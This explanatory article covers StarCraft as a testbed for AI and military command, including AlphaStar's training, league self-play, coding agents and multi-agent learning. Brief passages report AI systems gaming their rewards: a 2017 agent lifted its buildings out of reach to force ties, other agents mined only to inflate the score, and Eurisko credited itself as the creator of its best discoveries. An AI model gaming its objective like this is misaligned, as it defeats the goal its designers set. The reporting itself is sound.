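# StarCraft, AI and the question of training AI for warfare

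## Strategy games and military command: the basic ideas

Real-time strategy (RTS) games are war games in which all sides gather resources, build and fight without taking turns. The best known in AI research are StarCraft, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998, and its sequel StarCraft II. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have used such games to test whether a program can plan with many units, hidden information and little time. Military commanders need the same ability, and some of the people who first proposed the games as a test had battlefield systems in mind. Armed forces have since used both StarCraft and the methods by which programs learned to play it.

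### One match of StarCraft

In StarCraft, two players usually face each other. Each starts at one spot on a map with a few workers, who mine two resources, minerals and vespene gas. Players spend these on more workers, buildings that produce soldiers, the soldiers themselves and research that unlocks stronger ones. A player wins by destroying every building the opponent owns. This takes from a few minutes to an hour, according to *StarCraft II*, a 2017 paper by Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues at Blizzard and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Each player also picks one of three "races". Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, describe the Terrans as versatile, the Protoss as strong but slow and expensive to produce, and the Zerg as cheap, weak and numerous.

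Minerals spent on one thing can't be spent on another, so much of the game lies in choosing what to buy. A player who spends early on workers will be rich in ten minutes but is nearly defenceless now. A player who "rushes" instead sends a small army at once, hoping it arrives before the opponent has one. If the attack fails, the attacker usually has the weaker economy from then on. Research carries a similar risk. Buro and Furtak point out in *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research* that a player who puts too much into upgrades has too few units and becomes easy to attack.

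The right choice depends on what the opponent is doing, but players can see only what is near their own units, a rule called fog of war. They send scouts to see more. A scout may find two infantry buildings where a cautious opponent would have one, and the player has to decide whether an attack is coming or the second building is a bluff. What the scout saw is out of date a minute later.

Units on low ground cannot see up a slope, a narrow passage lets a small force hold off a large one, and a player who pulls a damaged unit back for a few seconds can keep it fighting. During a battle, the player must also keep giving orders to the base, or production stops. Players call running the economy "macro" and handling single units "micro". Ontañón and colleagues divide the same work by how long a decision lasts, which is roughly three minutes for strategy, thirty seconds for the tactics of a group,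 and one second for the control of one unit. One person does all of this. Most people issue between 30 and 300 commands a minute, and professionals sometimes exceed 500.

### Why programs found it harder than chess or Go

A chess program can look ahead by trying a move, then each reply, then each reply to that, and comparing the positions it reaches. This method requires a known position, a manageable number of moves and time to compute. In StarCraft, players usually can't see the whole map, have too many possible actions to search this way, and must act in real time.

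A StarCraft program has information only about its own units, what they can see, and what it saw earlier, so any plan depends on a guess about the rest. Ontañón and colleagues give the original game's speed as 24 frames a second, so the situation can change every 42 milliseconds. Both players also act at once. David Churchill, a computer scientist who organises the longest-running contest for StarCraft programs, told Walter in *Why StarCraft is the Perfect Battle Ground for Testing Artificial Intelligence*, "In StarCraft, if I'm not shooting you, you're shooting me." Actions take time to finish, so an order may be out of date before the unit has carried it out.

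The most quoted difficulty is the number of possible moves. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step for their system, AlphaStar. Each action combines a type of order (out of several hundred), any subset of the player's units, a target on the map and the time of the next action, so the choices multiply. Other estimates differ widely because they assume different controls. The 2017 paper gives about 10⁸ for a program that points and clicks as a person does. Ontañón and colleagues assume a program that commands each of 50 to 200 units separately in every frame, with about ten options per unit, and arrive at 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰. They also estimate the number of possible game states. The positions alone of 400 units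 on a map of 128 by 128 squares give 16,384⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁸⁵, compared with roughly 10⁵⁰ states for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go.

These numbers rule out checking every possible action, but they do not measure difficulty very well, since nearly all of the 10²⁶ actions are pointless and a person never considers them. Buro and Churchill (2012) argued in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* that complexity alone was not a good reason to study the games. They were interested in the games because people coped with the complexity and, at that time, still beat the machines.

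Another difficulty is the delay between a decision and its consequences. A chess game lasts about 80 moves, while a 25-minute StarCraft game has 36,000 frames. Constructing the wrong building in the second minute may lose a battle in the fifteenth, and a program that learns from results has to work out which of several thousand decisions caused the loss. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

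StarCraft also has no single best way to play. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the game to rock-paper-scissors, and Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* records an example from 2011 among bots (programs that play a game by rules that people wrote or that the programs learned). Skynet won 26 of its 30 games against UAlbertaBot, which won 29 of 30 against a third bot, Aiur, which in turn won 19 of 30 against Skynet. A program that trains against one opponent may therefore learn to beat that opponent while becoming worse at the game overall.

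### The game as a formal model

Researchers describe all this as a partially observed game. At each step *t* the game has a state sₜ, the full truth about every unit, building and stockpile on the map. No player sees the state. A player receives an observation oₜ, the part of sₜ that the fog leaves visible, and picks an action aₜ while the opponent picks an action bₜ. The rules then produce the next state, with a little randomness:

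sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)

Each player also receives a numerical reward rₜ₊₁. In a full match, it is 0 at every step until the end, when it is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, and its policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses. Because a single observation hides so much, a good policy depends on everything the agent has seen and done so far: π(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). The aim is to make the expected return as large as possible, where the return adds up later rewards:

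Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends partly on the opponent's action, so a policy can only be judged against a particular opponent or mixture of opponents.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues built seven small practice games for it. In one of them, nine marines (Terran infantry) face four roaches (Zerg ground units). The agent gets +10 for each roach killed and −1 for each marine lost, and whenever it kills all the roaches, four more appear along with five new marines.

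This example uses invented numbers and covers only the first wave. An untrained agent behaves in two ways equally often. Sometimes all the marines shoot the same roach; they kill all four roaches and lose three marines, for a return of 4 × 10 − 3 = 37. Sometimes each marine shoots whatever is nearest; they kill two roaches and all die, for a return of 2 × 10 − 9 = 11. The average return is 24. Concentrated fire scores 13 above that average, so the training procedure raises the probability of the actions the agent took. Scattered fire scores 13 below it, so the probability of those actions goes down. The agent then concentrates its fire more often, without anyone having taught it tactics, and as the average rises, later results are compared with a higher number. In the real system, a neural network, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers, computes both the policy and the running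 estimate of the expected return. Training adjusts those numbers in proportion to G − v, the return minus the estimate. A small bonus for unpredictability keeps the agent trying alternatives.

The 2017 agents had 600 million steps of practice on each task, over six years of play at the pace of an intermediate human. Their average scores show where this simple method worked:

| Practice game | Random actions | Best learning agent | DeepMind's human tester | Top-ranked human |
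|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk a marine to a marker | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Marines against roaches | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Gather minerals and gas | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build marines from a small base | <1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The agents did well where a reward followed soon after the action that earned it. They made almost no progress at building marines, where the first reward came only after they had built workers, then supply depots, then barracks.

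On the full game, the agents never beat the easiest opponent that ships with StarCraft II. The most successful agent trained with the win-or-lose reward lifted its Terran buildings off the ground and moved them out of reach until the 30-minute limit produced a tie. Vinyals and colleagues also tried a richer reward, based on the score that Blizzard shows players after a match, which rises as they mine and falls as they lose units. Most agents trained with this reward built nothing and let their starting workers keep mining, which raised the score but could not win the game. Anyone who designs a reward for an AI military planner has the same problem, and the definition of winning is much less obvious.

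### Command, plans and simulations

Command and control (C2) is the military term for how commanders direct forces, including the staff, procedures and communications they use. A StarCraft player does only part of this, because units receive and obey each click at once. In an army, an order passes through people who must receive it, understand it and have the fuel to carry it out, and their reports can come back late or wrong.

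A course of action is one candidate plan for a military task. To take a town, a staff might draft one plan that sends the main force over the northern bridge, another that feints there and crosses to the south, and a third that waits for artillery. The staff would then compare the plans before the commander chooses one. A course of action is closer to a StarCraft player's opening strategy than to a policy in the sense above, because it sets out in advance what the force will do, while a policy supplies an action for whatever the agent observes.

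A wargame is a simulated conflict in which the players' decisions shape what happens, so an opponent can surprise them with an idea they didn't expect. Officers can run one with a map, dice and a colleague who plays the enemy. A combat simulation is a computer model of movement, detection and losses that works out the consequences of its builders' assumptions. It can run without players, for instance a thousand times with two fixed plans to find the average casualties. A StarCraft match is a wargame played inside a combat simulation whose physics and weapons Blizzard invented and balanced for fun.

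Military staffs used computers for planning long before any program could play StarCraft. An AI researcher wrote in The Conversation in 2019 that US planners used AI scheduling tools for the buildup of forces before the 1991 Gulf War, and that generals used computers extensively to war-game possible strategies.

### How the games became a research test

A computer program had an early success at war games in a tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction hobby game. For its annual fleet contest, each player designed a navy on a budget of one trillion imaginary credits, weighing some fifty factors for every ship. Douglas Lenat, then an assistant professor at Stanford, gave the game's concepts to Eurisko, a program that invented and tested rules of thumb. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes fleet design as one of eight fields he tried it on, and Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of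 its Own* (1984) tells the story from Lenat's side. Eurisko ran about 10,000 simulated battles, changing the fleets after each one. Most human entrants brought around twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle it lost fifty ships and sank nineteen, all but one of the enemy's.

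Eurisko won the 1981 championship easily. The organisers changed the rules and announced the final version only a week or so before the 1982 event, and Eurisko won again. According to Lenat, they then told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

The program's part in this is less clear than the legend suggests. Lenat read its results each morning, occasionally weeded out a mistake, and put the credit at 60 per cent his and 40 per cent Eurisko's. The contest also tested fleet design, with almost no command in battle, and Eurisko's fleet exploited the rules. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of changes to the contest, Housman (1982) complained that some games had run past 400 turns without a result, a sign that the rules rewarded armour too well. Eurisko could exploit its own scoring too. One of its rules of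 thumb rose steadily in value until Lenat found that it only located the most highly rated discoveries and entered its own name as their creator.

Michael Buro of the University of Alberta brought real-time strategy (RTS) games into research. In 2001 he began the Open Real-Time Strategy project (ORTS), a free game engine for experiments, and from 2003 he called on other researchers to join. A position paper by Buro sets out a research agenda for better AI in popular multiplayer games. In a longer article, Buro and Furtak were more open about the work's military purpose. They described RTS games as "simplified military simulations" and said the project's long-term goal was to build AI systems that surpass human experts in real-time command and control. They expected such simulators to become the core of "automated combat and battlefield decision–support systems". They also repeated a forecast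 that a fifth of the US armed forces would be robotic by 2015, and thought there was a good chance of a strong autonomous command and control system "within a couple of years". Both predictions were far too early. Even in StarCraft, no program reached the top human rank until AlphaStar did in 2019.

Buro and Furtak thought the field lacked the kind of competition that had driven computer chess. Game companies would not open their products to outside programs, so Buro built his own game, ORTS. The University of Alberta ran ORTS contests from 2006 to 2009. In 2009 hobbyists and researchers got BWAPI, an interface that reads and writes the memory of the original StarCraft while it runs, and the contests moved to StarCraft.

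Weber (2010), in *AIIDE 2010 StarCraft Competition*, adapted the ORTS rules for a first tournament at a conference on AI in digital entertainment. The tournament had four events, from small skirmishes to the complete game. *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (EIS, 2010), the report of the University of California, Santa Cruz group that ran it, lists twenty-eight teams. Overmind, from Berkeley, won the main event with swarms of fast flying units that picked off undefended targets. A former tournament player then beat the best bots. Overmind did not return in 2011 because its makers had found that a simple early rush by any race defeated it.

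The organisers automated the event that year, increased the number of games from about 60 to 2,340, and required entrants to publish their code so that others could build on it. Progress was still slow. Ontañón and colleagues report that on one online ladder the best bots ranked between D and D+, while average amateurs ranked between C+ and B. Most bots followed hand-written rules. AIIDE's *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* lists the 2026 contest as the eighteenth, and the bots still play the 1998 game.

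In 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard released the StarCraft II Learning Environment, the first time the game's maker had supported the research. The package let a program start games, receive observations as simplified map layers and send back actions much like a person's clicks. It ran many times faster than real time and came with a large collection of anonymous human matches. Vinyals and colleagues used some 800,000 of these to train networks to predict players' actions and the winner. Churchill, who had advised DeepMind on the tools, guessed in WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017) that a bot would need five years to beat a human. The release also let researchers use Blizzard's map editor to draw new terrain, define new units and set new rewards. Researchers working for the US Army later used the editor to make a battlefield called TigerClaw, which *Learning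 to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (2022) shows with standard military map symbols in place of Blizzard's aliens.

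## How an agent learns to play a full game of StarCraft

DeepMind's 2017 agents could not beat the easiest built-in opponent in StarCraft II. In December 2018 their successor, AlphaStar, won all ten games against two professional players. In 2019 a revised version reached Grandmaster, the rank for the top 200 players in a region. Both versions first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by reinforcement learning against a growing population of other agents. Vinyals and colleagues published the full method for the revised version in *Nature* in October 2019.

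### What the agent observes and what it can do

At each step, the game sends AlphaStar a list of up to 512 units and buildings instead of an image of the screen. The list gives the type, owner, position, health and current orders of each. AlphaStar also receives a coarse map of 128 by 128 squares and some totals, such as the minerals in stock. The fog of war still applies, but the list contains details that a person would have to estimate or remember, such as how soon a visible enemy can fire again.

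The agent builds each action from a series of small choices. Suppose it sends three Stalkers, Protoss machines that walk and shoot, up a ramp. The network picks the type of order (move), then how long to wait before it next observes the game, then the Stalkers one at a time, and finally a point on the map. Each choice depends on the ones before it. Leaving out some minor choices, the probability of the whole action is

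π(aₜ | hₜ, z) = π(type) × π(delay | type) × π(units | type, delay) × π(target | type, delay, units)

where every factor also depends on hₜ, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and on z, a summary of a human strategy. The network therefore never has to list the 10²⁶ possible actions. It chooses from a few short lists in turn.

The network uses a transformer, the design that also underlies language models, to compare every unit on the list with every other, and an image-processing network to handle the map. A memory component called an LSTM carries information from step to step, so a building the scout saw in minute three can still affect a decision in minute five. One network controls the whole army, unlike systems in which each unit chooses its own actions.

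AlphaStar goes straight from what it has observed to its next action. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that AlphaStar used no search-based planning of the kind chess programs use to look ahead, so it never produces a course of action that someone could read beforehand and compare with another.

### Copying people

DeepMind started from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. For each moment of a game, the network received what the player could see and gave a probability to every option for the next order. Training then raised the probability of the order the player gave. Researchers call this imitation learning.

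People play StarCraft in many ways, and an agent that averaged them would play none of them well. DeepMind therefore summarised the player's strategy in each game as z, which records the first 20 units and buildings the player made and everything that appeared later. The network received z along with the observations, so it learned what players do after a particular opening. DeepMind left z blank for a tenth of the training, so the network also learned to play without a given strategy.

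A second round of training used only 16,000 games won by very strong players. It raised the agent's win rate against Elite, the game's strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, from 87 to 96 per cent when both sides played Protoss. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement from the helpless agents of 2017 to the level of a good amateur. On Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, the agents that had only imitated people earned an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of ranked human players.

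Human games stayed important afterwards, because trial and error alone rarely finds a good strategy in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will build them late, fly them badly and lose more often. Training then steers it away from aircraft, although an agent that had mastered them might win. To master them by chance, it would have to get thousands of steps right in a row.

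DeepMind therefore kept pulling the agent back towards human play during reinforcement learning. It penalised the agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation agent. In some games it also gave the agent a z from a human match and extra reward for following it. Part of that reward depended on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human built a supply depot, a barracks and a refinery, and the agent built the barracks, then the depot, then the refinery, two substitutions turn one list into the other.

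Smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss on both sides, measured how much each use of human data contributed. The ratings are on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's Very Easy opponent scores 418:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
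| The same, with human strategies (z) to follow | 1,540 |

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only fields with many human demonstrations. Warfare is a poor fit because no army has records of a million comparable battles.

### Learning from wins and losses

DeepMind again used the win-or-lose reward for reinforcement learning and did not discount it for delay, so γ was 1. As with the marines and roaches, training compared each result with the network's prediction, the value estimate V.

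During training, the value estimate also used what the opponent could see, which made it much more accurate about who was winning. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82 per cent of their games, compared with 22 per cent for agents whose value estimate used only what their own side could see. The policy never had the opponent's information, and DeepMind no longer needed the value estimate after training.

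The computers that played the games ran slightly older copies of the policy than the one in training. Each recorded action therefore needed a correction:

ρ = min( π_new(a) / π_old(a), 1 )

If the old policy chose an action 40 per cent of the time and the new one would choose it 10 per cent of the time, the action gets a weight of one quarter.

A further addition, the upgoing return, protects good moves from blame for later mistakes. Suppose an agent wins a battle in minute six, throws away its army in minute eight and loses the game. The ordinary return is −1 for every action, including those that won the battle. The upgoing return follows the game forward for as long as the next action is at least as good as V predicts:

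Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + Gₜ₊₁  if the next action is at least as good as V predicts
Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + V(hₜ₊₁)  if it is worse

When the agent blunders, the training method uses the value (V) of the position just before the blunder. If V was +0.1 before an earlier battle and +0.4 before the blunder, the battle scores +0.3, and training makes the actions taken in that battle more likely.

### Why self-play goes in circles

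An agent can get unlimited practice through self-play, in which it plays copies or earlier versions of itself. DeepMind's programs for chess and Go improved quickly this way. But self-play can fail, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose an agent plays its latest copy and happens to favor rock. Paper wins most often, so training makes paper more likely. Once the agent mostly plays paper, training favors scissors, and then rock again, so each version beats the previous one but the agent never becomes harder to beat.

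Strategies in StarCraft can also form such circles, and the agent forgets old answers as it learns new ones. In DeepMind's small-scale tests, an agent trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against past versions. But against the past version each found hardest to beat, the self-play agent won only 46 per cent of its games, while the agent with mixed training won 71 per cent.

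One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays all its past versions equally often. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the resulting mix of strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each option a third of the time. But fictitious self-play wastes practice. If an agent almost always beats 99 of its 100 past versions and always loses to the other one, it spends 99 per cent of its practice on opponents it can already beat. It can also win about 99 per cent of its games without learning to beat that one.

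AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which gives more games to the opponents that cause trouble. Agent A meets past opponent B with probability

P(B) = f(chance that A beats B) / Σ f(chance that A beats C)

where the sum runs over every candidate C. The usual choice for f is (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the chance of winning and a larger p concentrates the games on harder opponents. With p = 2 and three past opponents, the numbers come out like this:

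| Past opponent | Chance of beating it, x | (1 − x)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Even | 50% | 0.25 | 28% |
| Hard | 20% | 0.64 | 71% |

The three weights add up to 0.90, so the hard opponent gets 0.64 / 0.90, or about 71%, of the games. An opponent that the agent always beats has weight 0 and gets no games until the agent starts losing to it again.

This rule can also go wrong, because a beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little. For agents in that position, Vinyals and colleagues used f(x) = x(1 − x), which is largest when the agent has an even chance of winning. The same three opponents then get 18, 50 and 32 per cent of the games.

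### The league

DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents, because every agent in it was trying to win against everyone. A person who wants to improve might ask a friend to attack with the same strategy over and over, and league training adds agents that play the friend's role. Twelve agents learned at once, and the system regularly saved frozen copies of them as new opponents. By the end, the league held almost 900 players.

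Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each race, and DeepMind wanted to make these three strong. Of their games, 35 per cent were self-play, 50 per cent were against past players chosen by the formula, and 15 per cent were against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat or against old exploiters.

Another three agents, the main exploiters, trained only to beat the current main agents. An exploiter could succeed with a single rush that the main agents couldn't stop, without playing well in general. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, the system stored a copy in the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation agent. The exploiter then searched for another weakness, while the main agents had to learn to stop the rush.

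The last six, the league exploiters, played against all past players and looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. David Silver, one of AlphaStar's lead researchers, compared exploiters to the sparring partners a boxer picks to sharpen one part of his technique, as Kahn (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*.

In the small-scale tests, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. DeepMind also searched the league's match results, across all three races, for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70 per cent of the time. About three million cycles included an exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents nearly always beat older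 ones, so their training had mostly stopped cycling.

The method is general, and a German project later copied it for battle simulators. However, a main agent learns to stop only the attacks that other agents in the league have found, and a person may think of a different one.

### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar's first opponents were Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, two professionals from the same team. It beat TLO 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and MaNa 5–0 a week later. DeepMind kept the games secret until a livestream on 24 January 2019. Some military papers later misstated what AlphaStar had achieved.

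All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. TLO normally plays Zerg. MaNa is a Protoss specialist, and one ranking site placed him 38th in the world. The agents had trained for up to 14 days. They could see everything their units saw across the whole map at once, while a person sees one screenful at a time and has to move the camera. The players faced a new agent in each game, so a weakness they found in one game might not exist in the next.

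During the livestream, MaNa played and won one more game, against a prototype that had to move a camera as people do. He kept raiding the agent's base with a flying transport, and the agent responded the same way each time instead of sending a few units to stop the raid while the rest of its army attacked.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considered three explanations for the prototype's loss to MaNa: the camera was too hard for the agent to manage, it had trained for only seven days, or all the agents had exploitable flaws and MaNa had finally found one. He thought the first two mattered most. The prototype seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. The agents that played TLO had also trained for only about a week, and in training they lost 94 per cent of their games against the agents that beat MaNa. But he could not rule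 out the third explanation, and later games on the public ladder made it look more likely.

### Did it think better or click faster?

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and took 350 milliseconds to react. It concluded that the agent had won by making better decisions. Many players disagreed after watching the fourth game against MaNa. He had a large group of Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar surrounded them with Stalkers on three sides and teleported each damaged Stalker to safety while the others kept firing. "What we saw there, that's not human," the commentator Kevin van der Kooi said, according to Vice's *DeepMind's 'StarCraft' Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive*.

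This kind of play doesn't show up in averages. Korzekwa measured the recordings in five-second slices and found that MaNa's fastest moment in their second game, at 615 actions a minute, came early, while he was flicking between his workers and his main building for no obvious purpose. AlphaStar's peak in that game was 495, during a battle, and nearly every action had a use. In 15 recordings of professional matches, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute while fighting, and he found no clear case above about 450. Six times, AlphaStar stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. Korzekwa decided which actions belonged to a battle and admits he may have misjudged some, but the gap is wide. A few days after the livestream, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players.

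Surprise also helped AlphaStar. The AI researcher Vanessa Volz told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, that it had built unusual numbers of Stalkers and workers, which the professionals did not know how to counter. She could not tell whether it had out-thought them or only "out-surprised" them.

Canaan et al. (2019) argued that no game can offer a fully fair comparison between a program and a human, because the program would have to be nearly human in body, mind and social life to compete on equal terms. An army would have no reason to want equal terms, and would want a machine that can control forty vehicles at once. But controlling Stalkers precisely is a different ability from choosing a good plan, and the January matches are weak evidence that AlphaStar could choose good plans.

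### The rating on the public ladder

For the next test, DeepMind restricted the agent on the advice of professional players. AlphaStar had to move a camera, and outside the camera's view it received only the position, owner and basic appearance of visible enemy units. In a test of agents trained only to imitate people, the camera restriction lowered the win rate against the Elite opponent from 96 to 87 per cent.

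DeepMind also capped the agent at 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. The game's own counter can record one of these actions as up to three, so the cap is hard to compare directly with human players' action rates. Orders took effect after a delay of about 110 milliseconds. The agent also chose in advance when to look at the game again, on average after 370 milliseconds, so it could react late to a surprise. TLO, who had become a co-author of the *Nature* paper, wrote that the agent now had excellent control but did not feel superhuman.

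From July 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the European server against players who had agreed that they might face it. The final agents had trained for 44 days and played 30 games with each race. They were rated 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level and higher than those of 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, AlphaStar won 61 of its 90 games against high-ranking opponents.

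Those games were close to ordinary competitive play, so they are much stronger evidence than the December matches. But the agents played on only four maps, and most opponents met an agent once without knowing what it was. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the games therefore do not measure how easily a person could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Strong players learn an opponent's habits over a series, and an enemy in a war would study a machine commander.

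The recordings suggest that AlphaStar had plenty of weaknesses to exploit. Korzekwa looked at games by suspected AlphaStar accounts during the trial and saw the player wall itself into its own base, crowd its army into a narrow passage to chase one cleverly placed unit, and keep using a tactic that was not working. Oriol Vinyals, the lead author, told reporters that 50 to 100 people could probably still beat the final version.

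David Churchill, who had guessed in 2017 that a win over a human was five years away, called AlphaStar the strongest program for any StarCraft game, but said it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level" and was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. His criticism is compatible with AlphaStar's rating, because an agent can beat nearly everyone who plays normally and still lose to a player who deliberately uses an unusual strategy.

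OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built to play the team game Dota 2, had a similar record, beating a professional team and 99.4 per cent of the people who played it online. But OpenAI simplified some of the game's rules, limited players to a subset of the characters and wrote rules by hand for how the agent did certain tasks, whereas AlphaStar played the full game.

### The cost, and what came after

Each of the twelve learning agents used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) for 44 days and played 16,000 matches at a time. Together they used 384 chips, and the training would have taken a single chip about 46 years. Once trained, an agent needed only one good consumer graphics card to run. DeepMind considered its StarCraft challenge complete.

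Few others could afford to continue. Ben Weber, who had organised the 2010 contest for StarCraft bots, responded to the January matches with *What follows AlphaStar for Academic AI Researchers* (2019). He considered the game solved and advised university researchers to work on smaller problems, since they lacked DeepMind's chips and its help from Blizzard's engineers. Churchill's later comments suggest that it was too early to call the game solved.

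Some groups tried to reduce the computation that league training needs. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source agent with a smaller network, new roles in the league and hand-written rules that guide its exploration. It has no official rank because Blizzard had not given its developers access to the rating system, so it can't be compared exactly with AlphaStar. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the exploiters greatly increase the computation needed for training and lists further attempts, from 2021 and 2024, to improve the procedure.

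AlphaStar remains the reference point for agents that learn the full game by reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still treats AlphaStar's wins over professional players as the milestone.

By 2026, AI could produce strong players in a different way, by writing programs that play the game. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, a description of StarCraft II, a raw interface to it and an empty file. Each agent wrote a program, watched it play, looked for the cause of its failures and rewrote it. The finished program then played on new maps with no AI model involved. One agent investigated a win that had nearly run out of time. It found that its army had no record of where the enemy's buildings were and was wandering, so it added a systematic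 search of the map, and the next win took 67 per cent less time.

The game's built-in opponents have ten levels, and *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists the top three as cheating ones. Huang and Xiao scored each program over 16 games at the level for which the agent had developed it:

| Coding agent | Elite (level 7) | Highest cheating level (level 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | not reported |
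| Claude Fable 5 | 59% on average | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12, 16 and 16 wins in three sessions | 16, 5 and 12 wins in three sessions |

Astra's sessions against the Elite opponent averaged more than 14 wins out of 16 within an hour, using a tiny fraction of the computing that AlphaStar's training took. But DeepMind put Elite at about the level of a human in the gold league, far below Grandmaster, and AlphaStar's agents could beat it before they had any reinforcement learning. The coding agents' programs have no rating against people. Their performance also depended on the opponent used in development. Astra's best program developed against the highest level won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels, while the programs it wrote to beat Elite won at most one game in six against the highest level.

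## How separate units learn to act together and to communicate

AlphaStar controls its whole army from one network, which has to receive information from every unit and send commands back a few times a second. Machines on a battlefield may be miles apart, and the enemy will try to cut them off from each other. Jakob Foerster, then at Facebook AI Research, said in Science News' *AI can learn real-world skills from playing StarCraft and Minecraft* that cars or drones scattered over long distances "won't have consistent, reliable and fast data connection to a single controller". Researchers therefore also use StarCraft for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn and act at once. Each agent controls one unit and acts on what that unit can see.

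### One agent per marine

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) made this into a standard test, known as SMAC. It has 14 small battles and no economy. In one, five Marines face six. In another, three Stalkers have to back away as they shoot to beat five Zealots, which fight at close range. In a third, six Zealots have to block a narrow corridor against 24 Zerglings.

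Each agent sees a circle of radius nine around its own unit and can shoot at enemies within six. For every unit in the circle, it gets the distance, direction, health, shield and type, and for allies also their last action. It can't tell a teammate outside the circle from a dead one. At each step the agent can move, stop or attack one enemy in range. The whole team receives one reward, which depends on damage, kills and victory. *Shapley Machine* (2025), for example, uses a version that gives 10 points for a kill and 200 for a win, and scales the total so that a perfect battle scores 20.

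In the formal model, each agent *a* has its own policy πᵃ(uᵃ | τᵃ), where uᵃ is its action and τᵃ is everything it has observed and done so far. The next state depends on the joint action (u¹, …, uⁿ), and all *n* agents receive the same reward *r*. The enemy follows a fixed script, so it counts as part of the environment.

If five marines win, the reward does not show which of them helped. Each marine's situation also keeps changing because the other four are still learning. A marine may learn that it can advance safely while two others cover it, and then those two learn to do something else. Treating the team as a single player avoids both problems but creates far too many options. Against six enemies, each marine has 12 actions, so five marines have 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions. In SMAC's largest marine battle, 27 against 30, the number is about 10⁴².

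### Training with full information, acting on local information

Most of this research relies on training in a simulator, where the training program can use the whole map and every agent's observations to judge how good an action was, while each agent's policy receives only what its own unit sees. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. Similarly, AlphaStar's value estimate used the opponent's information during training.

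Science News compares the central program to a dance instructor who gives pointers in rehearsal but not during the performance. In the version by Foerster's group, the program estimates for each unit what would have happened if that unit had acted differently and the others had not changed their actions. If the team would have won just as easily with one marine standing still, that marine gets no credit for its shots. Three teams of five units trained this way won most of their battles, about as many as centrally controlled teams did.

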